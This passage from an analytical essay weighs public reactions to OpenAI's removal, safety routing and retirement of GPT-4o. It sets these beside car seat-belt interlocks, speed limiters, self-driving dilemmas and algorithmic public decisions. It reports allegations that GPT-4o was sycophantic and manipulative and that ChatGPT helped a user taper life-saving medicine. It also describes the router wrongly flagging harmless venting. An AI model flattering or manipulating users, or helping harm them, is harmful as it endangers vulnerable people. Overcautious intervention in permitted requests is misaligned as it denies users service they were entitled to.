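Only the routing was clearly a moral override. The removal and the retirement also replaced users' stated choices, but OpenAI presented both as product decisions. Safety concerns may have contributed to the retirement, though OpenAI did not give them as its reason. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already credited GPT-5 with avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and Wu quotes an employee who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

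The routing was also a fairly mild override. Users could still raise any subject and get an answer, but they couldn't refuse the switch to another model. OpenAI claimed that the other model's replies would be more helpful and beneficial, not that these users would have chosen it on reflection. This makes the routing ordinary paternalism, in which the company and its medical advisers decided what counted as a good reply.

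### What the first protesters objected to

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts end about six weeks before Turley explained the routing, so they are evidence only about the removal.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Other users objected to losing the choice. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent telling a child, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" OpenAI had said only that it had a better product, but this user took the removal of GPT-4o as a judgement about what users ought to want. People can evidently resent a company as paternalistic even when it has not tried to protect anyone.

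Lai tested whether people who complained about lost choice were also more likely to protest in terms of rights. Software used a list of phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice. It used a separate list, with terms such as "consent", "democracy" and "user control", to identify rights-based protest.

| Score | Meaning | Example | Posts | Share with rights-based protest |
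|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No loss of choice, or only a sudden change | "without warning" | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| 2 | An explicit loss of choice | "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% |
| 3 | Coercion | "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

Of the posts scoring at least 1, 27.7% contained rights-based protest, compared with 14.9% of posts scoring 0, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts scoring at least 2, compared with all others, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). The same posts were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal, with a ratio of 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96). Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned individual grievances into a collective protest about rights.

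The evidence for this is weak. The pattern at the higher threshold depends entirely on the 31 posts in the bottom row, 16 of which contained rights-based protest. The whole collection came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of it, so a few people could have produced much of the result. The two measures also overlap in meaning, because someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on them is already close to saying that it needed their consent.

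The word list also missed about nine in ten of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice. Its published accuracy figures imply that those readers saw this complaint in roughly 45% of posts, while the list flagged about 6%. Many posts in the comparison group therefore made the same complaint in different words, so the risk ratios are a poor guide to how strongly lost choice and talk of rights are associated. The figures still support the simpler finding that a large share of these protesters minded losing the choice.

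Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also had to fix GPT-5's faulty system for assigning questions to models and raise its usage limits. Some users were presumably angry because the new product worked badly.

### Different complaints in Japanese and English

Talk of rights may also partly reflect how English speakers protest. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Emotional attachment was the main content of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Criticism of matters such as how OpenAI ran its platform made up 8% of the English posts and 1% of the Japanese ones, and insults made up 9% and 1%.

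The difference in attachment is too large to be due to chance. The differences in criticism and insults rest on very few posts. Six English posts and one Japanese post contained such criticism. Naito attributes the contrast to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to see themselves as closely connected to others and so describe a broken relationship, while English speakers see themselves as more independent and so protest or joke. But people who post in English live all over the world, and the two groups may just use X differently.

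Naito also put each post into a single category. One Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond ended by writing, "Please let us choose the earlier model again." Naito counted this post as attachment, although the user also asked for the choice back. Japanese users may have minded the loss of choice as much as English speakers did, but expressed it as grief. Counting only explicit demands for rights could underestimate how much an override has upset people.

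### Eight months of posts

Wu's study, from August 2026, is the only one of the three that covers both the routing and the retirement. It includes 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into them. About 57,400 posts were clear enough to classify, and 48% of those made a specific demand. The table covers the posts with demands, each of which could make up to three.

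| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or undo interventions in how models behave, including routing | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
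| Provide a fair transition, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |

Claims about autonomy and rights were therefore common but not dominant. Users demanded more control in about a tenth of the posts Wu could classify. They raised rights more often as a reason than as a demand. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 29% mentioned users' rights or fair treatment, and 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with the model.

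Users' reasons also varied with what they were demanding. Half of the posts that asked for more control cited users' rights. Among posts that opposed interventions such as routing, 39% complained that the alternatives were not good enough, 30% cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, and only 15% cited rights. As in the experiments on refusals, much of the anger seems to have been about getting a worse answer. If so, a better substitute might have satisfied many of the people OpenAI rerouted, although it would have done little for those who wanted control as a matter of principle.

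These figures are provisional. Wu has checked the coding of reasons, using 200 posts and one human reader, but not yet the coding of demands. The category for interventions combines routing with stricter filters and other changes to models' behaviour, so it can't isolate reactions to routing.

### The people whom routing was meant to protect

OpenAI had serious reasons to intervene. On 26 August 2025, a week before it announced the routing, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. On 6 November, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was too eager to please and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the November cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう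 ("Remember Who Did What"), a Japanese website that tracks such incidents, lists both the August and November cases.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes new suits by eight American states in October 2026. Not all the recent cases concern GPT-4o, but some show what can happen when a chatbot does as it is asked. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a dead woman's parents allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Unlike the protesters, who blamed OpenAI for interfering, the parents blame it because its chatbot failed to intervene.

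OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users, or 150,000 of every 100 million, had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. Another estimate is that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Finding them inevitably means disturbing many others. OpenAI estimates that 500 in every million messages (0.05%) contain signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would find 450 of the 500, but it would also flag almost 10,000 harmless messages, or about 22 false alarms for every real case. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem. It accepts some false positives to catch enough of the dangerous conversations, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

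In a Reddit question-and-answer session about a later model, GPT-5.1, users said that venting about work or describing violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game had triggered the router, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Altman conceded in a post on 14 October 2025 that the company's caution had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", as quoted in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*.

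### Did routing help them?

Nobody appears to have published a study of what happened to the people whose messages OpenAI rerouted. The available evidence compares the models' replies.

In October 2025, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge replies in difficult conversations. An updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about self-harm and suicide, 39% fewer in those about other serious mental health problems, and 42% fewer in those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so the standard for an undesirable reply was somewhat uncertain.

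The benefit of routing also depended on which version received the message, and the versions changed within weeks. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) provide evidence from outside OpenAI. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had software score the 2,100 replies out of 10. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In the result they consider most critical for safety, from a conversation with a 17-year-old who discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation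 about panic attacks, however, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

All three models scored about 8.8 for empathy, so Keeman and Keeman argue that the protesters were wrong about what they had lost. That conclusion seems hasty because the scores were all close to the top of the scale, no human rated the replies, and the scoring tool belongs to Michael Keeman's own company. The tool may have scored the models alike because it doesn't detect the warmth that users noticed. The finding about crises is more persuasive because it matches the clinicians' judgements, but neither study tested the router on real users.

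Routing probably gave some people in danger a better reply, but it might also have done harm, for instance if a distressed person felt rejected by the sudden change of tone and stopped talking. OpenAI could have measured both effects by first introducing the router for a random group of users and following up with them. According to Gizmodo, the company later stopped sending sensitive queries to its reasoning models, partly because it considered its ordinary model, by then GPT-5.2 Instant, better able to handle them.

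### How much a vocal minority shows

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is only a rough guide to how many people protested. The company had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, that total includes many who could not have chosen the model. Paying customers had to select it deliberately, and some may have given up after the routing began. Even a share that small can be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000. Far fewer than that posted. Wu found 6,270 accounts, which wrote almost ten posts each on average.

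Most other users were probably indifferent. The Decoder notes that many ChatGPT users never explore its models, whereas OpenAI's forum on Reddit attracts enthusiasts. Someone who never chose a model has no stated choice for the company to override, so their indifference is not evidence of whether they would accept an override. Other users may have had messages rerouted without noticing, like the shoppers in the budget-app experiment whose restriction was hidden.

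People who benefited are even harder to hear from. A person who gets a better reply during a suicidal crisis may never learn that OpenAI switched models, and is unlikely to post about it under a hashtag. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users indicated possible suicidal planning in a given week in late 2025, and that 0.1% chose GPT-4o on a given day in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the time periods differ, but it suggests that the router affected two minorities of similar size, one of which organised a campaign while the other stayed almost silent. The posts are good evidence of what angered people, but they can't show whether most of those affected objected.

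### What made people angry

Losing GPT-4o would have upset many users however OpenAI had handled it. Wu found that posts peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, even though users had two weeks' notice. The peak doesn't show that notice was useless, because the movement had had six months to organise by then and OpenAI did not back down as it had in August. But notice wasn't enough for people who considered the model a friend.

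Secrecy also contributed to the anger. The most common demand in Wu's study was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility. The company had announced the routing in advance, but a blog post does little for someone whose chatbot suddenly changes its tone mid-conversation. By the time of the Reddit session, users were describing replies with a label showing that another model had written them. They still objected, asking what a model selector was for if OpenAI could ignore it.

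The most likely main cause is the lack of an exit, which the removal, the routing and the retirement had in common. Of the posts that made a demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o. Switching to a competitor did little for people attached to this particular model. Lai quotes a user who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

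The removal affected all users, but the router singled out individuals because of what they had said, and many took this as a sign that OpenAI thought they were unstable. One Reddit user asked why the company was discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent customers who only wanted to vent. This complaint was less common than demands for access, but it was specific to the moral override, and a better replacement model would not have resolved it.

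Paying customers on Reddit asked for a way to turn the router off. This would have met many objections, but the people most attached to GPT-4o, including some of those OpenAI most wanted to protect, would probably have been among the first to use it. The company could instead have asked users in advance, while they were calm, whether they wanted ChatGPT to switch models if they seemed to be in danger. For those who agreed, the router would have been following their own earlier choice. OpenAI would still have had to decide what to do about those who said no.

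## Do drivers accept cars that refuse or override them?

Cars offer the longest record of machines that restrain their users for moral reasons. American drivers were disconnecting a device that kept their cars from starting about fifty years before ChatGPT's customers asked OpenAI for a way to turn off its router. Unlike a few months of posts about GPT-4o, the record on cars is long enough to show whether anger at an override fades.

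### The seat-belt interlock

American carmakers had to fit lap belts and shoulder harnesses in the front seats from 1968, but few people wore them. In cars built between 1968 and 1971, 9 to 16% of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6% wore both, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, told carmakers to install either automatic protection, such as air bags, or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front wasn't belted. Most chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them.

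NHTSA tried to stop both tricks with its next rule. From 15 August 1973, new cars without automatic protection had to have an ignition interlock, which let the engine start only after the people in the front seats had sat down and then fastened their belts. The agency meant this as a stopgap until air bags or automatic belts were ready.

At first the device raised belt use. Researchers who watched traffic at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. NHTSA surveyed 19 cities and found rates of 67% and 28%. A belt lowers a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%, so the device presumably saved lives.

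NHTSA had barely tested the seat-belt interlock. The Transportation Research Board could find only one earlier trial, in rental cars. Drivers with an interlock wore belts on 56% of trips, not significantly more than drivers with two kinds of buzzer (49% and 51%). A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own. Later in the decade, overall belt use had fallen to about 20% and owners had disconnected many of the interlocks, according to an NHTSA survey reported in Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine.

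The interlock also annoyed people who were willing to buckle up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the system had bugs and that carmakers had only about six months to prepare. The device also made no exceptions. Spiekermann and Pallas describe a driver who wanted to move a car ten metres without a belt. That car still moved while the alarm beeped, but a car with an interlock would not have.

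Time's *SAFETY* reported that the House of Representatives, impressed by the number and vehemence of the letters Congress had received, had voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement. The rule had lasted 14 months when the final act became law on 27 October 1974. The act barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

The backlash against a hard intervention also led to a limit on buzzers, which kept NHTSA from using a stronger reminder. The agency's replacement was a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tried an eight-second version in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore both belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder.

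Letters to Congress, like posts under #keep4o, come from people who care enough to write. A nationwide survey in 1978 is better evidence of wider public opinion. By two to one, the public preferred that the government require automatic crash protection rather than force people to wear seat belts, whether with a device like the interlock or with fines. An air bag protects a driver who has chosen not to wear a belt without overriding that choice, much as Fred gets his diamond if someone quietly moves it into box A. But air bags are a much weaker substitute than moving the diamond, since on their own they reduce deaths by only about 10%.

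### Seat-belt laws and acceptance

Defenders of overrides can reply that Americans also opposed seat-belt laws and then got used to them. FEE's *The Fraud of Seat-Belt Laws* (2002), which opposes the laws, cites Gallup polls in which opposition to fines for not wearing a belt rose from 71% in 1973 to 78% in 1977. In July 1984, 65% still opposed belt laws, according to Business Insider. New York passed the first state law that year, and by 1992 41 more states had followed. Observed belt use rose from 14% to 62% over the same period. It is now about 92%, according to AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline*.

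People can wear a belt and still resent the law that requires it, though. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a car just because someone was unbelted, and 69% in the others, nearly all of which allowed a fine only after a stop for something else. Some drivers probably wore belts to avoid a fine. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* supports coercion by arguing that appeals to liberty did not make belt laws ineffective. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the objectors changed their minds.

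Better evidence that they did comes from Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. They used survey data from 49,674 people on rules including American belt laws, European smoking bans and Dutch speed limits, and ran six experiments with 4,629 people. In the experiments, half the participants read about a rule that was about to start, and the others read about one that had been in force for a year, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). Reactance was stronger before a rule took effect than afterwards. People facing a new rule thought more about what they would lose, while people living with it thought more about what society gained.

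The interlock doesn't fit this pattern well, since drivers who had it in their cars disconnected it and complained until Congress acted. Perhaps the anger would have faded if Congress had waited. But surveys about long-standing rules leave out rules people hated enough to get rid of, so they may make opposition look more temporary than it is. The *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions*, which covers measures such as lower speed limits in Britain, found that support for some measures rose after they began, but not in every social group. It had little data from after the measures began.

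### Why the law lasted and the device did not

Drivers can disobey a seat-belt law, whether because they are only moving the car across a driveway or because they object on principle and will risk a fine. The interlock, by contrast, stopped every unbelted driver every time. It also applied only to people who had bought a new car, so a neighbour with a 1973 model could drive as before, whereas a state law applied to both of them.

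People could also challenge a state law by referendum. In Massachusetts, where a radio host had led a revolt against an earlier seat belt law, only about 32% of people wore belts in late 1993. Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law* describes how the legislature passed a new law in 1994 over the governor's veto, and how opponents secured a referendum on it. By then the radio host no longer played his original role, and the movement had lost much of its support. Drivers who disliked the interlock could write to Congress, but disconnecting it was the quickest remedy.

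It's hard to say how much these differences mattered, because belts and opinions had changed too. The interlock arrived when most people found belts uncomfortable and few were convinced they helped. By 1985, 86% of Americans believed belts saved lives, though only 41% used them, according to a study that Marist Poll describes. A belt law in 1973 might have failed as badly as the interlock.

More recent polls give a rough idea of whether decades of belt laws have made seat-belt interlocks acceptable. *Public Support for Vehicle Technology to Prevent Operation by Impaired Drivers* (Ehsani, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports that 57.1% of 2,274 adults surveyed in 2022 thought all new cars should have them. The Day reports that over 80% of people favoured stronger reminders but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock. Even on the higher figure, more than four in ten Americans did not support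 the interlock, though only about one in ten now goes without a belt. Many people who wear a belt therefore don't want a car that requires it. Some may worry about faults, and others may dislike the compulsion.

### Warnings, stiff pedals and speed limiters

The European Union chose a gentler device for speeding, which endangers other people as well as the driver. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have *intelligent speed assistance*, which reads the speed limit from road signs or digital maps and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The carmaker can choose a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back, or an automatic reduction in speed. Drivers can override the last two by pressing the pedal harder, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The regulation bars any system that prevents drivers from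 exceeding the limit. Drivers can also switch the system off, but it comes back on whenever they restart the car.

The EU made speed assistance compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) cites an estimate that it could eventually reduce EU road deaths by 20%, even if drivers can override it. That depends on drivers leaving it on, and errors give them some reason to switch it off. Hyde's *Speed limit warning fail* (2026) reports that one car tested by Thatcham Research, the MG ZS, displayed the wrong limit a quarter of the time. A companion rule from the European Union (2023) provides for national authorities to collect data on how long drivers wait before switching the system off. Such data would come close to measuring acceptance the way a bank could if it disclosed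 a hidden filter and counted how many customers kept it.

American drivers have mostly had to imagine anti-speeding technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, reports its survey of 1,802 of them in *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024). Each driver answered questions about one of three versions of the technology, assigned at random.

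| What the car does above the speed limit | Found it acceptable | Would accept it coming on at every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 64% | Nearly 60% |
| Makes the pedal harder to press | 50% | 51% |
| Restricts acceleration | 52% | 48% |

People preferred the warning, as the ladder of interventions would suggest, but didn't clearly distinguish between the stiff pedal and the limiter. *ISA in the USA?*, the study behind the survey, found that the preference for warnings shrank after adjustment for other differences between drivers. It also found that people were 21% more likely to say they would keep the stiff pedal switched on than the limiter.

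About half the drivers asked about the pedal or the limiter said they would often override it. The 52% who accepted a limiter were therefore accepting one they could override, and some of them might reject a limiter with no override. Frequent speeders were 20% less likely than other drivers to find the technology acceptable.

Acceptance depended heavily on how far over the limit the driver was. Only a quarter to a third of each group would accept intervention at 1–2 miles per hour over, while majorities of all three would accept it at 10 over. Most people in Grossmann's box experiment also set a cap, but well above the number they thought best. Volvo has capped its new cars at 180 km/h, and drivers cannot exceed this. The company admitted that the decision was controversial and that it might lose customers, but few drivers outside Germany would ever notice the cap.

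### Drunk drivers and other people's driving

Alcohol detection would be a much more forceful intervention, because the car would refuse to let someone drive. The EU requires only a standard connection that makes it easier to add an alcohol interlock later. A 2021 US law required the Department of Transportation to write a standard by November 2024 that would make new cars prevent impaired people from driving. Ehsani and colleagues found that 63.4% of Americans supported this law. They also asked which technologies all new cars should have.

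| Technology | Agreed that all new cars should have it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue warning | 77.3% | Warns |
| Impairment prevention | 64.9% | Stops the person driving |
| Seat-belt interlock | 57.1% | Stops the person driving |
| Speed warning | 53.1% | Warns |
| Phone blocking | 37.4% | Removes an option |
| Speed limiter | 30.7% | Removes an option |

More people wanted a car that refuses to carry a drunk driver than one that only warns a speeding driver, so severity does not determine an intervention's popularity. Protecting others doesn't explain the ranking either, since phone blocking and speed limiters protect pedestrians and other motorists but came last, below a seat-belt interlock that mainly protects the wearer.

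People may have favored the devices they thought least likely to restrain them. About half of American drivers admit to having driven at least 15 miles per hour over the limit in the past month, and most people have a phone. Far fewer expect to drive drunk, and people who always buckle up would rarely notice a seat belt interlock. Ehsani and colleagues instead suggest that Americans have strong social norms against drunk driving. Both explanations could be right, since people probably find it easier to condemn something they don't do.

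Alcohol is also a special case because drinkers can misjudge whether they are fit to drive. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* reports that volunteers who had drunk past the legal limit did not realise it, and often said they would feel comfortable driving. A drunk driver is a little like Mill's man on the unsafe bridge, who doesn't know about the danger. Sober people can support the device as protection against a choice they would disown the next morning. Of these technologies, it comes closest to acting on idealized values, and it is among the most popular. But it only has to measure alcohol in someone's breath, which is much easier than predicting what they would want after long reflection.

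The survey had a completion rate of 31.6%, so its percentages may be somewhat off. Support for limiters was also much lower than in the Insurance Institute's survey, where about half of the limiter group thought requiring the technology in all new cars would be a good idea. Drivers in that survey considered one technology, which they could override, while respondents here judged six, and some may have pictured a limiter with no override.

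### Self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers

People rarely have to choose between their own life and a stranger's, but programmers of self-driving cars may have to write a rule for that choice. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online studies with 1,928 Americans about cars that could save pedestrians by killing their own passengers. The maximum score in the table is 100.

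| What participants judged | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 182 | 76% said yes |
| Whether the car should sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian | 451 | 23% approved |
| How likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a relative, or one that would protect them | 259 | 19 for the first, 50 for the second (medians) |
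| A car that kills its passenger to save ten: as moral, for others to have, and to buy | 267 | 50, 50 and 33 (medians) |
| Whether the law should enforce such a sacrifice to save ten | 376 | Average between 33 and 46 |
| How likely they were to buy a self-driving car with such a rule, or without one | 393 | 21 with it, 59 without (medians) |

Participants thought the sacrifice was right and were glad for other people's cars to make it, but they didn't want such a car themselves or a law that required one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if such a law put people off self-driving cars that crash less often, the extra crashes could kill more people than the law saved.

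These participants rated the sacrifice as equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, and they were more willing to see the law enforce it on algorithms than on people, so they don't seem to have been objecting to machines. In Bigman and Gray's driving scenarios, by contrast, people much preferred a human to make life-and-death decisions. The questions were different, though, and someone can think a rule is right for a car and still want a human to decide.

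The gap between approval and purchase may be less general than it looks. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that participants slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths when they imagined riding alone, but turned against it when they imagined riding with others. Some of what looks like selfishness may therefore be loyalty to a spouse or a child. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) reports the criticism that participants had too little information about the utilitarian option and should have considered the situation as both passenger and pedestrian. This could well narrow the gap, since most people are pedestrians at times, but it is only a suggestion for an experiment.

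Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, tested behaviour in a virtual-reality car instead of asking for opinions. Participants generally spared as many virtual people as they could, and one condition tested whether they would sacrifice themselves to do so. The result supports the finding that people approve of saving the greater number. It doesn't show that people would accept a car that decides for them, because the participants were driving and nobody was in real danger.

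### A rule for everyone else

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people all ride in self-driving cars and also walk. Once a year, one car has to kill either its single passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, each person has a 1% chance per year of dying this way. If every car sacrifices its passenger, the chance is 0.1%, so even a selfish person should prefer the second rule. But someone who secretly reprogrammed their own car to protect them would avoid nearly all of the remaining risk. If everyone did this, each person's risk would return to 1%.

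In this example, people should welcome a law, because it would stop their neighbours from cheating too. The participants didn't, so the temptation to cheat can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that the law would bind only people who bought a self-driving car, so anyone could avoid it by continuing to drive. The questions also asked participants to imagine being in the car, where they would notice the law's risk to them as passengers more than its protection of them as pedestrians. Some people may also think that a government has no right to require a car to kill its owner's child, even to save more people.

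Seat belts posed no such social dilemma. A belt protects its wearer whatever other people do, so drivers who disconnected the interlock gained no safety at anyone else's expense. Drivers still objected to the interlock, which suggests that people dislike being constrained in itself, as well as when it makes them worse off. *Vaccination policy reactance* similarly found that people felt more reactance to a vaccine mandate that applied to them than to one that applied only to others, and the difference was greatest among those who opposed mandates.

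People find it easier to accept a car that restrains someone else. Ford and Volvo have sold car keys that let an owner set a maximum speed before lending the car to a relative or an inexperienced driver. The owner uses the car to override another person and can still drive as fast as before. Similarly, some people wanted chatbots to refuse objectionable requests but disliked having their own refused.

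People may accept a rule more readily if it binds everyone. The IIHS suggests that a federal mandate could reduce resistance to speed assistance, because drivers worry about annoying others by going slowly. But its figures offer only limited support for this. When asked to suppose that most other cars had the technology, 52% of the limiter group said they would want it in their next car, the same share that found it acceptable without that assumption. A larger share, about 70% of drivers whichever version they were asked about, would want the technology if their insurer charged them less for not speeding.

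## Would people let machines decide for the public, and do they change their minds?

When a machine grants parole or divides a public budget, its decisions bind everyone, including people who never agreed to let it decide. A driver who dislikes speed assistance can switch it off or buy an older car, but a prisoner can't choose another parole board. An AI that acted on humanity's idealized values would also bind people who never agreed to it, and it would have far more power. Attitudes toward machines in government may therefore be a better guide to whether the public would accept such an AI than attitudes toward gadgets.

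### Who makes the final call?

Most Americans have used AI, but few would let it make important decisions about people on its own. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, almost three-quarters of whom had used a major AI tool. When asked about parole, hiring, college places, loans and who gets a medical procedure first, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision. For each of these decisions, about half (45% to 54%) said AI should play no part.

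Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says people seem to draw the line at unsupervised decisions, but many would not accept AI assistance even when a human makes the final decision. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring on those terms, and only 26% with parole. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, but the panel would have to be badly skewed for a majority of the public to support either use. In a smaller poll by YouGov (2026), 23% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased ones.

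People answer differently when they are choosing only for themselves. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people. Each person imagined one of four situations, such as applying for a bank loan or contesting a traffic fine, and was assigned a human or an algorithm to decide the case. They were given information about the cost, speed and accuracy of each and could then switch. For the loan, 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% for the fine.

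Some of the gap between these figures and the Rutgers ones is explained by what people were told. Across the four situations, 61% of people chose the algorithm when it offered a better price and 43% when the price was the same, while 65% chose the human when they knew nothing about either one's accuracy. Schaap and Bosse found that people mostly chose the option with the higher return when investing. But the Rutgers question was also about a rule for everybody. A borrower may pick the algorithm because it saves her money and still want a person to be responsible for decisions about borrowers who have no choice.

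People also tended to keep whatever they were first assigned. Of those the survey assigned to an algorithm, 62% stayed with it. A government that introduced algorithms before asking people about them could mistake this tendency for consent.

### An algorithm that shares out money

In at least one experiment, most people preferred a machine to make a decision about fairness. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had 192 participants, nearly all of them students, earn tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired the participants and asked them to choose whether an algorithm or a person would redistribute each pair's tokens. The person had nothing to gain and had been asked to "make a fair decision". If the partners disagreed, chance decided. Everyone did this six times with different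 partners.

The algorithm copied the judgements of 506 people in Britain and Germany, who had said what they would do in every situation that could arise. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other had earned none, 76% of these people left the tokens alone and 22% split them equally. The algorithm therefore made these choices with probabilities of 76% and 22%.

Participants chose the algorithm over a human 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to prefer it only when the human might be biased. To create that possibility, they had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings and, in one version of the experiment, revealed the picks to the players and the human decision-maker. Players could then fear unfair treatment from a decision-maker with different taste. The share choosing the algorithm was 63% when the picks stayed secret and 64% when they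 were revealed, so fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference.

A more likely explanation is how the researchers described the two options. The algorithm drew on the views of "several hundred" people, while the human was a single stranger, so some participants may have been drawn to the group's views rather than to the machine. Chugunova and Luhan accept that worrying about one person making an odd decision could have influenced the choice, although participants who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. A version of the experiment in which a human applied the same survey results would settle the question.

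After seeing the decisions, participants rated their satisfaction and the decisions' fairness on seven-point scales. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than machine decisions, even after the researchers accounted for how much each participant had won or lost, though the difference in fairness was only borderline statistically significant. Getting the decision-maker they had chosen made no difference to their ratings. So people can prefer a machine in advance and then like its decisions slightly less than a human's.

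Consistency mattered far more. Participants tolerated decisions that departed from their own idea of fairness, as long as the decision followed some recognisable principle, such as splitting everything equally or letting people keep what they had earned by effort. When a decision followed no such principle, fairness ratings dropped by about 1.4 points, whether a human or the algorithm had made it. This was true of 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'. The algorithm had made separate draws for tokens gained through luck, effort and talent, so it could split the tokens one player had worked for and then let the other keep a lucky win.

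Each part of such a decision reflected what some people sincerely thought was fair, but few of them would have defended the decision as a whole. An AI that combined a large population's values piece by piece could make the same mistake when much more than a few euros is at stake.

### Machines compared with politicians

Apparent public support for replacing politicians with AI depends a lot on the wording. The 2019 edition of European Tech Insights, a survey run by IE University in Spain, covered eight countries. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* says that a quarter of people would "prefer" AI to make important decisions about running their country. The survey report makes the weaker claim that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour of letting it do so.

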